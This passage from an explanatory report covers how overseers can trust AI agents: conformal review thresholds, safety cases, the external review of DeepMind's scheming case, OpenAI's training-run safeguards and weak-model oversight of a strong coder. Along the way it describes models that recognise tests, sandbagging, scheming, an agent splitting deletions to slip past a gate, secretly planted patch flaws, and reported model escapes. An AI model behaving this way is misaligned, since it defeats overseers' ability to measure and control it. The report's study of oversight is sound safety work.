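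Suppose an audit by either agent costs $1 and a clinician's review costs $40. The average cost per case is then about $12.80 with Sonnet 5 (1 + 40 × 0.296) and about $16.70 with GPT-5.4. A hospital could use that difference to choose between them.

The comparison is less exact than it looks, because an agent that states only a few distinct confidence levels allows only a few thresholds. Gemini-3.1-Pro used five levels, and the only rule that met the target with the required margin sent every case to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence better predicted whether its answers were correct. Yet Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for 33.9%, because the nearest threshold available to Qwen overshot the target by 11 points. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

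The study also shows why a rule needs testing on fresh cases. Across the range of targets, only 46% of the rules qualified when they were set to meet the target exactly on the first half of the cases, while 95% qualified with a margin of 5 points. GLM-5.2 failed despite that margin because it sent so few cases to review that its reliability depended almost entirely on its own uncertain accuracy.

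The results depend heavily on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be. GPT-5.6-Luna qualifies if they are right 90% of the time, but not if they are right 88% of the time. Reviewers see the cases the agent was least sure of, which may also be harder than average for people. The assumption also prevented any review rule in the study from exceeding 90% reliability. At a target of 85%, every system already needed review for more than nine in ten cases.

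A READY result supports deploying a particular agent on one kind of case, with a particular review rule and reviewers of a stated quality. Chatrath and colleagues say it is a claim about the aggregate, not about any individual case. Of the 264 audits that Sonnet 5 completed without review in the second half, about 43 (16%) were wrong. That error rate may be tolerable in a retrospective audit of hospital quality, but it would far exceed a 1% limit for an irreversible act. A clinician with one unreviewed verdict has no guarantee that it is correct. The framework allows an extra limit on severe failures, but the main analysis counts every wrong verdict equally.

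### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations rest on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in use as in a test. Many current models can tell, or at least guess, that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

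The effect on the inference is easy to write down. Let s be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, and suppose that it fails at a rate f₁ when it suspects one and f₀ when it doesn't. The failure rate in use then exceeds the rate in testing by

(s in testing − s in use) × (f₀ − f₁).

Suppose s, the share of cases in which the system suspects a test, is 96% in testing and 6% in use. If the system never fails when it suspects a test and fails 5% of the time when it doesn't, its failure rate is 0.2% in testing and 4.7% in use.

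The Institute's figure supplies only one of the four numbers. If the model suspects a test equally often in real use, or if suspicion doesn't change what it does, the product is zero and the average also applies to real use. The 96% figure means that the tests contain little evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which is the case that matters, but it isn't evidence that the results are wrong. Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate. But if the model voiced suspicion in 960 of them, only 40 tests can show how it behaves without suspicion, and they support a limit of only about 7.5%. Even that limit may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

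Adding more tests of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average. An overseer would learn more from checking how often the same suspicion appears in the model's output during real work, and from making tests that are harder to distinguish from real work. The 96% figure comes from alignment tests, so it is a stronger reason to doubt safety scores than to doubt a score for freelance projects.

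### When the average is the right figure

An average is a good basis for a decision that covers many similar, low-stakes tasks at once. Suppose a company has to choose between two agents for 100,000 address updates a month, and staff can correct each failure in a few minutes. An agent with a success rate 2 percentage points higher will save about 2,000 corrections a month. The company doesn't need to predict which updates will fail, because it makes one decision for all of them and no single failure matters much, as in Christiano's low-stakes argument.

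The company can make the comparison much sharper by giving both agents the same test tasks. Say that agent A succeeds on 92% of 1,000 tasks and agent B on 90%. If each agent had its own random set of tasks, the error bar on the 2-point difference would be about 2.5 points, too wide to name a winner. On a shared set, the tasks that both pass or both fail drop out of the comparison. If A alone succeeds on 3% of the tasks and B alone on 1%, the standard error of the difference is

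√((0.03 + 0.01 − 0.02²)/1,000) ≈ 0.6 points,

so the error bar is about 1.2 points and A is the better choice. The test tasks should be a random sample of the company's own address updates, which takes care of the weighting problem as well.

Averages can also support a decision about a single expensive task if a bad result costs little more than the attempt. A client who would otherwise pay a freelancer $1,000 could give the project to Fable 5.2 first and hire the freelancer only if the result isn't good enough. At a success rate of 41.3%, the attempt saves $413 on average, so it's worthwhile if running the agent and checking its work cost less than that. The calculation assumes that the project resembles those in the benchmark, that there is time for a second attempt, and that the client can recognise bad work.

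## What does a safety case let a decision-maker conclude?

A benchmark score or a clean track record can justify deploying an agent only if the tested or past tasks resemble the work the company will give it. Neither establishes that resemblance, so someone has to argue for it. A safety case gives the full argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

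Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, so that developers can explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

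### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a top claim that names the system, its use, its setting and preferably the time period it covers. It divides this claim into sub-claims and gives evidence for each, with an argument for why the evidence supports the sub-claim. It also lists reasons the argument might be wrong, which safety engineers call *defeaters*.

For the database agent, the top claim might be: *this version of the agent, working behind the guard on the customer database, will lose no data permanently in its next 1,000 changes, and will make no more reversible mistakes than staff can correct within a day.* The guard is the small program from the staged rollout, which copies the affected data before any irreversible change. The case could then look like this:

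| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Every irreversible change passes through the guard | Database permissions, and attempts by engineers to get around them | A script that the agent writes might reach the database directly |
| The guard always leaves a copy that the company can restore | Inspection of the guard's code, and a clean record of 1,000 changes | Only about 20 of those changes used the guard |
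| A person takes over any task that the agent is likely to get wrong | A certificate before each task, with a lower limit on the chance of success | The certificate's assumptions may not hold |
| Staff can keep up with the remaining mistakes | A benchmark score, and the time that each correction takes | Real tasks may be harder than the test tasks |

The certificate, the clean record and the benchmark score each support a different sub-claim, so none can replace another. A high benchmark score, for example, doesn't show that the guard works. Each also depends on an assumption, which becomes another claim that needs evidence. Policy certificates for language-model agents don't seem to exist yet, so the company would probably have to use a calibrated risk score in the third row.

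Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published outline for AI systems that places evidence directly under the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Suppose the evidence is that a model failed 50 hacking exercises. To conclude that the model poses no risk, someone has to argue that any model able to mount a new kind of attack would have passed at least one, and a reader may well disagree.

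A safety case gives the decision-maker a prospective judgement, made before the release and about that release. This judgement is seldom a calculated probability. If the top claim depends on every sub-claim, the case is no stronger than its weakest inference. For example, if the agent's scripts can bypass the guard, a million clean changes that went through the guard are no evidence about the next change that bypasses it.

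### Putting a number on an argument

An overseer with a 1% limit on failures would like to know how probable the top claim is. The simplest method is to add up the doubts. Suppose the company considers three ways in which the agent could lose data for good. It puts the chance that a change bypasses the guard at 2%, the chance that the guard itself fails in the next 1,000 changes at 5%, and the chance that the mix of work shifts towards deletions, so that the 5% no longer holds, at 3%. The probability of a permanent loss is then at most

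2% + 5% + 3% = 10%,

whether or not the three are independent. The 5% came from the confidence horizon, so a guarantee that looked like 95% is worth 90% once the case includes the conditions it depends on.

Long arguments get low confidence figures under this method. If a case has ten necessary sub-claims and its authors are 95% sure of each, their confidence that all ten hold is between 50% and 95%, and about 60% if the doubts are independent. A careful team that writes down ten assumptions therefore gets a lower figure than a careless one that writes down three. The figure is also hard to interpret. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is faulty, so 60% confidence in the argument doesn't mean a 40% chance of harm.

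Another approach asks how much each piece of evidence should change the reader's mind. For a claim C and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

odds of C after E = odds of C before E × P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false).

Suppose a safety case claims that a model lacks some dangerous ability because it failed a test for that ability. One reviewer thinks a model without the ability would fail 95% of the time and a model with it would fail 10% of the time. Failure is then 9.5 times as likely if the claim is true, which raises a 50% prior in the claim to about 90%. A second reviewer suspects that a capable model would fail on purpose half the time. That raises a capable model's chance of failing to 55% and lowers the ratio to 1.7, so the same prior rises to only 63%. The reviewers reach different conclusions because they disagree about what a capable model would do, and the test result can't settle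 that.

Overlapping evidence makes the problem worse. If the model fails a second, independent test with the same likelihood ratio, the first reviewer's confidence rises to about 99%, but it should stay near 90% if the second test mostly repeats the first.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried this method when they reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, but decided not to publish numbers, for much the same reasons. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) explains that the likelihoods were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. More precise arithmetic would also not resolve the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use. The reviewers instead graded the evidence in words, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.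 The exercise forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but they found its outputs "not directly useful".

Assurance 2.0 aims for *indefeasible confidence*, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. On this view, a confidence figure is most useful once the argument is logically sound and the case's authors have dealt with the recorded doubts, because a percentage attached to an unsound argument hides the flaw. But an overseer can't compare "moderate confirmation" with a limit of 1%. The reviewers suggest that developers state their confidence in the top claim, or at least say which parts of the case they consider weakest. Identifying the weakest parts is easier, and it gives the overseer a place to start checking.

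### The review of DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published its safety case in 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it has since replaced. The case is about *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm in this way, which avoids the harder task of proving that the model has the right goals. The argument has two steps:

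1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both the stealth of a top human and *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two, as its results on test tasks show.

The second step adds a safety margin because the conclusion needs only one of the two claims of inability to be true, but the margin shrinks if both could be wrong for the same reason. If DeepMind were 80% sure of each claim, and the two doubts were independent, it could be 96% sure that at least one was true. *Sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, could invalidate both sets of results at once, and DeepMind's confidence could then be as low as 80%. The reviewers found no proof in the safety case that the model wasn't sandbagging.

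Six people carried out the review, each working about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the top claim at the start and a chance to comment on a draft at the end. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and listed concerns, so that they wouldn't adopt one another's views. Then they examined its scope and logic, worked out their own routes by which the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that the safety case was inadequate. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias people naturally have towards a safety case they wrote themselves.

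Many of the problems were in the top claim. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. A decision-maker can't tell what approving the claim would permit without knowing which of these it covers.

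The reviewers also disputed the first step of DeepMind's argument, which was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. They cited two accidents that required no stealth, only access to a privileged system and a failure of the usual checks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes.

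The CrowdStrike example is the better one, since Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Neither example shows exactly how much stealth a saboteur would need, because the people involved weren't trying to do harm or hide anything. But if checks can miss an accidental flaw in an update that crashes millions of computers, a saboteur might get the same flaw through by making it look accidental. DeepMind had labelled its evidence for this step "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short analogy with human employees.

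The test results held up better, but only for narrow claims. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, and only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They gave the same ratings to the matching claims about situational awareness. An overseer's decision to deploy the model depends on the broader claim.

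The reviewers couldn't tell whether this safety case had informed the release of Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research, even after reading DeepMind's safety framework and the document it published with the model. If it was research, some of their criticism is harsh, because they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and its tests, which made the review possible, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. Still, readers of a published safety case for a released model will naturally assume it helped justify the release.

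### Safe by design or safe on inspection

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that most AI safety cases begin too late. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design, and revise it until the system goes out of service. They identify hazards early and change the design to remove them. AI alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to argue that a finished model doesn't do dangerous things in tests. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash."

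This undercuts a common reason for using safety cases in AI, which is their record in safety-critical industries. If AI developers borrow the name without the methods, that record is no evidence that their version works. Feakins and colleagues would still have developers use safety cases, and want a case to cover decisions such as which data to train on and whether to adopt a new design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

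They also warn of *paper safety*, in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. This risk is greatest when the people writing the case start with a finished product and a release date. A company that began the database agent's safety case during design might have added the guard because the case required it, but a company that began a week before release, with no guard in place, would be under pressure to argue that the agent didn't need one.

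One objection is that a frontier model isn't much like an aircraft. Engineers know why a wing holds, but developers can't yet explain most of a model's behavior by how they trained it, so a record of careful training decisions may be weaker evidence than a record of careful wing design. The safety case will have to rely more on tests of the finished model. That seems a good reason to document training decisions as well, but without expecting the record to justify as much confidence as one for a wing.

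### Does the person deciding understand the case?

A sound safety case can still fail to help if the person who signs it doesn't understand it. A good case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this is becoming less true, because developers are in a hurry and AI can now generate documents that look coherent without anyone having understood the subject. They propose making understanding something an auditor can check.

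They ask for two documents. An *Understanding Basis* explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It covers whether the argument is coherent, whether evidence supports it, whether it agrees with outside knowledge, and whether its simplifications are "true enough" for the purpose. For example, treating the database agent's failures as independent might be true enough for address updates but badly wrong for deletions.

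In the *Personal Understanding Statement*, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision and has to support that claim. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and how that decision was framed. The decision-maker should be able to explain, reason with, predict from, challenge and revise each of these. For example, an auditor could ask a manager to predict what will happen if the guard's disk fills up during a deletion. A manager who has read only the summary probably won't know. The statement also records what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether that matters.

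How a question is framed can change the decision. A manager who is asked only whether to release the agent, and who doesn't understand its deletions, has to guess or refuse everything. Barrett and colleagues point out that difficulty in understanding one part may be resolved by changing another. The manager could instead ask which changes the agent should make, behind which safeguards and for how long. The manager might then release it for the 980 reversible changes and keep the 20 irreversible ones for staff, which takes much less understanding to approve.

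The researchers tried the method on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people and which wants an AI coding agent to write product code. They began by reusing DeepMind's case, but soon withdrew its argument about human oversight. They also had to consider whether the company could take the agent down in time, given that responding to a detected problem takes time, the agent's abilities might grow in the meantime, and its code would already be running in robots customers had bought. In their experience, the method changed the decision and the system as well as the documentation.

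This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers applied their own method to an invented company, and they haven't yet tried the tests of a decision-maker's understanding. A busy executive could also learn to pass such tests, much as authors learn to produce acceptable safety cases. But it would be hard to coach an executive to predict how a system behaves in unfamiliar situations without teaching them something about the system.

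### Safety documents for training runs

OpenAI has started to apply the idea before a model is finished. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each generation of models brings new abilities, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

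A Chinese news report, Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the contents. The documentation has to cover three layers of protection:

- **Training.** Staff and automated tools look for flawed tasks that would reward the model for cheating, and track whether it recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Several layers of security surround the model, testers keep trying to break them, and the company keeps records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.
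- **Monitoring.** The monitors should catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and the training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes up both in a *dissent report*. The training team must respond to the report. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run.

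The dissent report and the automatic pause are the most useful parts for an overseer. The report gives the overseer the case against approval as well as the case for it. The pause ends approval when monitoring stops working, so a mistaken "yes" doesn't have to stand until the end of the run. But OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it published them, and the people with vetoes work for the company whose schedule a veto would delay.

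A veto also needs a clear standard. *openai has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that OpenAI's rule for halting development when a model reaches a critical level of hacking ability lacks one. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that "would meet a Critical standard", but the company has never published that standard. The post calls the rule circular and asks companies to publish their criteria before they judge a model against them. For the database agent, this means the company should set its 1% limit before it sees the failure rate.

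Recent events at OpenAI give some reason to doubt that procedures are enough. The day after the guidelines appeared, the New York Times reported that executives had ignored two employees who warned them about weak security around the company's models. According to the report, republished as The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives wanted tests to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. On October 3, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in an essay that he had left. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blames the company's culture and its sprint from launch to launch, rather than a missing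 rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

### Should safety cases set the pace of AI?

Some people in the AI industry want to use safety cases to control how fast AI develops. Before deploying a model, a company would have to argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026) argues against this in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

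Westover first assumes that auditors can always tell whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. Westover thinks that using their judgement as the only safeguard would still be a mistake. A company could build a model, lock it away because the auditors judged it too dangerous to deploy, and then lose it to thieves who deploy it. Stopping at the last moment would also leave little time to reach an international agreement, and other countries have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later. Relying only on this safeguard could also discourage companies from releasing models or testing them on risky tasks, which would leave the public less aware of what AI can do.

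Westover's second point is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to make unprincipled judgements about confusing documents, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and Westover expects them to approve dangerous models.

Suppose one in five of the models that companies submit to auditors is dangerous. If auditors reject half of the dangerous models and a tenth of the safe ones, about 12% of the approved models are dangerous, down from 20%. If pressure leads them to approve nine in ten of both kinds, the share stays at 20%, so approval provides no information about whether a model is dangerous.

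Under the rule as Westover describes it, an unconvincing argument stops development, so the lack of a compelling case doesn't mean dangerous models would get through. Strict auditors who had never seen a convincing argument would stop everything. Westover lists this as a lesser worry, since the pause might last so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. Whether the rule is too weak or too strong depends on what auditors do when they are unsure. Westover's main objection is therefore a prediction about how people act under pressure. OpenAI's treatment of its two employees is evidence for it, though the executives involved were not independent auditors.

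Westover prefers rules that don't require anyone to judge an argument. One is a six-month lag before companies may use a new model for AI research, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has chosen for itself. Others are a ban on using models made after January 2026 for such research, and a cap on the computing power that goes into it. An inspector can check a date far more easily than a safety case. But a date has no connection with risk. The lag delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones, and it makes a dangerous model safer only if somebody uses the six months to study it or prepare for it. Westover wants these limits as a stopgap while companies improve their security and researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

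Before Westover wrote, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued in *Safety Cases* that safety cases can help developers show decision-makers that a system is safe and keep their existing safety commitments. They acknowledge open questions about the method. Buhl and colleagues also place the duty to explain on the developer, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before objecting to it. This is an advantage when evidence is scarce, provided the regulator is willing to say no.

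Two proposals address the objection that safety cases come too late. Buhl and colleagues want developers to justify developing a system as well as deploying it, and Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin before training does. Such a case could cover the company's security against theft, and reviewers could refuse a training run if that security were too weak. This answers the first half of Westover's argument reasonably well, but not the second, because it is harder to predict a model's capabilities before training than to test them afterwards.

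The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes conditional pacing, which would intervene later than Westover wants. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move staff and computing power to AI applications or making automated research safer. Westover thinks the evidence already justifies slowing down, and that waiting for a threshold means trying to slow down when disaster is already close, using methods nobody has tested.

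The two sides are closer on safety cases than on timing. Westover accepts that risk assessments should inform the pace of development but objects to making them the only constraint on it. A government could impose a fixed delay on every new model and still require a safety case at the end. A poor safety case would then be enough for the government to refuse a release, but a good one wouldn't exempt the company from the delay.

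## What remains of a guarantee when the system or its surroundings change?

A safety case covers one version of a system, for one use in one setting, and most of the guarantees in it assume that future cases will resemble past ones. After the company approves the database agent, several things can break that assumption:

| Change | What no longer holds | What the overseer can notice |
|---|---|---|
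| Staff start asking mostly for deletions | Conformal thresholds, benchmark averages and the confidence horizon | The new mix of requests, before anything fails |
| The supplier updates the model | Every figure measured on the old version | The version number, if the supplier announces it, and otherwise only worse results |
| The agent gains access to the payroll database | The safety case's claims about what the agent can reach | The new permission, though the failure rate may look the same |
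| The agent splits large deletions into small ones because the gate blocks large ones | Thresholds set on its earlier behaviour | Very little, because the risk scores improve |

Policy certificates are an exception in the first row because they widen when rare contexts become common. However, they can be wrong after an update that changes what each action leads to.

Wider permissions can make a guarantee useless even if it remains true. If a payroll mistake does 999 times as much harm as a success does good, the highest acceptable failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, so the agent's 0.5% rate is now too high.

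When an agent's behaviour responds to the overseer's rule, new cases depend on the data used to set that rule. This can happen without bad intentions. For example, staff who learn which requests go through will reword the others. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses one version of this problem, called *feedback covariate shift*. A valid method exists for that version, but the overseer has to know how the new inputs depend on the old data.

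### Reweighting for a known shift

An overseer who knows how the mix of requests has changed can still use old cases. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration case by how common its kind is now relative to before. At an error level of 10%, the threshold is the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. That total includes the new case's weight, and the method cautiously treats the new case's unknown score as infinitely high.

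Suppose irreversible changes go from 2% of the agent's work to 50%. In the record of 1,000 changes, each of the 20 irreversible ones gets a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25, and each of the other 980 gets 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51. The usual formula for the effective sample size gives

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 12,755 ≈ 78.

The record now provides as much information as about 78 equally weighted cases, because 20 changes carry half the weight. A new irreversible change has 25/1,025, or about 2.4%, of the total weight. If the allowed error rate is below that, the prediction set for the new change must include every possible outcome.

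Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal sets with a 90% target covered 90.2% of cases when the test data were not shifted and 82.2% when they were. Reweighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split because the effective sample was smaller.

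That test used the correct weights, but an overseer usually has to estimate them. The overseer can train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones. A request rated three times as likely to be new as old then gets a weight of 3. This requires a good supply of new requests but not their outcomes, so the overseer can estimate the weights before the agent acts on those requests. Estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage in the same test, but each case was only five numbers, and the text of a request is much harder to model. If only the mix of known request types has changed, weighting by type is enough, as in the deletion example.

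Reweighting can't restore a guarantee after a model update, because it assumes that the same request still leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. It also needs old examples of everything that now occurs, so it can't help with payroll changes if the agent has never made one before. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) mentions the option of choosing a stricter error level that covers every new distribution within a set distance of the old one, but the overseer then has to know how large the shift is.

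### Adjusting after every case

Gibbs and Candès propose a method that needs no knowledge of the shift. *Adaptive conformal inference* uses a working error level α(t), and updates it after each case:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and err(t) is 1 if the prediction set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working level by 0.009 and makes the next set larger, while each hit raises it by 0.001 and makes the next set smaller.

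Adding up the updates over T cases, starting from α(1), gives

average error rate − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

The working level can't drift far. Below 0, the set includes every outcome and can't miss, so the level goes back up. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level comes back down. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the average error rate differs from the target by at most

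(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

Starting from 0.1, this is 0.91/10 = 0.091 after 1,000 cases. The bound holds for any data, even if an adversary chooses it.

The average error rate can differ from the target of 0.1 by as much as 0.091 only when it is below the target, which is the safe direction. Too many misses would push the working level down, and it can't go below −0.01, so the average error rate can exceed the target by at most 0.11/10 = 0.011. After 1,000 cases, it must lie between 0.9% and 11.1%.

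The bound still allows many misses in a row. From a starting level of 0.1, eleven consecutive misses lower the level to 0.001. The twelfth case can also miss, and the sets include every outcome only after that miss takes the level to −0.008. If all twelve sets were {works}, an overseer who allows any change with that set would have approved twelve harmful changes in a row. A long run of hits allows an even longer run of misses, as a clean record did under a regret bound. After 900 hits the level is 1, and the next 112 cases can all miss.

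The method did well on stock market data. Gibbs and Candès predicted how much share prices would vary from day to day, and measured coverage over windows of about two years. They examined 12 stocks and highlighted four on which a fixed error level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed as close to 90% as it would have if its errors had been independent and random. A larger step size makes the method adapt faster, but also makes the sets swing between too large and too small.

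Without exchangeability, the guarantee thus applies to the long-run average rather than to the next case. A better algorithm couldn't avoid this, because if the supplier may replace the model tonight without telling anyone, today's data can't guarantee coverage for tomorrow's first prediction unless its set includes every outcome. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) explains that controlling the error probability at each point in time always requires some assumption about the data. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a compromise that controls coverage within every time window of a given length, under mild assumptions about the smoothness of the score distribution and of the estimates of its quantiles (the cut-off scores).

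A method can also achieve 90% long-run coverage with useless prediction sets, by including every possible outcome 90% of the time and none otherwise. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that correct long-run coverage doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any individual time.

### From predictions to actions

*Conformal Decision Theory* applies the same kind of update to actions. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give the system a dial λ that controls how cautious it is. If a higher λ means more caution (they use the opposite sign), the update is

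λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss(t) − α),

where the loss lies between 0 and 1, α is now the highest acceptable average loss, and η is the step size. The system becomes more cautious after a large loss and less cautious after a small one.

The method works only if enough caution eventually makes the system safe. There must be a level λ* such that, if the dial stays at or above it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most α. A moving robot may need several steps to stop. For the database agent, K could be 1, because the most cautious setting hands every change to staff. After t steps (from the Kth onwards), the average loss is then at most

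α + ((λ* − λ(1))/η + K) / t,

whatever happens in the world. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees have a "retrospective flavor", since they hold on average over what has already happened.

A guarantee about an average may not prevent a single bad event, as one of their tests shows. A simulated robot had to cross a busy junction, using recorded movements of real pedestrians, and keep an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With the smallest of four step sizes, it averaged 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. With the other three, it arrived in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. If the step size is too small, the robot reacts slowly when people come close, and the theorem doesn't specify which step size to use.

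The method suits another of their simulations better, in which a robot picks items off a conveyor belt and adjusts the belt's speed. The method kept failed grasps within a 5% limit while the robot still picked items quickly. A dropped item does little harm, so the average failure rate is the right thing to control.

### Weak overseers and a strong agent

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the same update to let weaker models oversee a stronger one. For each decision, their method does the following:

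1. The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
2. Several weaker models score every action.
3. Each action gets a penalty, which is the sum of the differences between its scores and the fallback's.
4. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.
5. It observes whether the action did harm, and adjusts λ.

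With a high enough λ the system always picks the fallback, so the condition about caution holds as long as the fallback is harmless and every other action gets some penalty.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. For about half the issues, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was the fallback. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed each patch in ten separate calls, each of which included only four random files from the project.

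| Target for flawed patches | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method tracks its targets well, but largely because of the update rule, so this is weak evidence that the reviewers can spot flaws. A company could do almost as well by letting the agent choose freely on a random 9% of issues and using the fallback on the rest. It would expect 5% flawed patches and 13.5% of issues solved, compared with 14.3% solved when using the reviewers, a difference of about two issues out of 300.

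The trade is also poor if security matters. With the 5% target, the system chose 15 flawed patches and solved about seven more issues than the fallback alone. That is worthwhile only if a security flaw does less than half as much harm as a solved issue does good.

Unlike a coin, the method adapts. In another test, the chance of a secret instruction rose from 20% to 80% after 100 issues and returned to 20% after another 100. With a 5% target, the method's rates of flawed patches in the three stages were 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8%. With an adaptive majority vote among the reviewers, the rate rose to 18.2% in the middle stage.

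Overman and Bayati also tried the method on text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or harm others to get ahead. In one game, a 10% target reduced avoidable violations from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward from 54 to 49. In another, the same target reduced violations from 30% to 8.2% and the reward by about a quarter.

The guarantee allows a run of harmful actions at the start. Suppose λ starts at 0 and has to reach 3 before the system selects the fallback. With the experiment's step size of 0.3 and a 5% target, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285, so the first eleven actions can all be harmful. An overseer can avoid this by starting with λ high and letting it fall, but a long safe period will eventually lower λ enough to allow a similar run.

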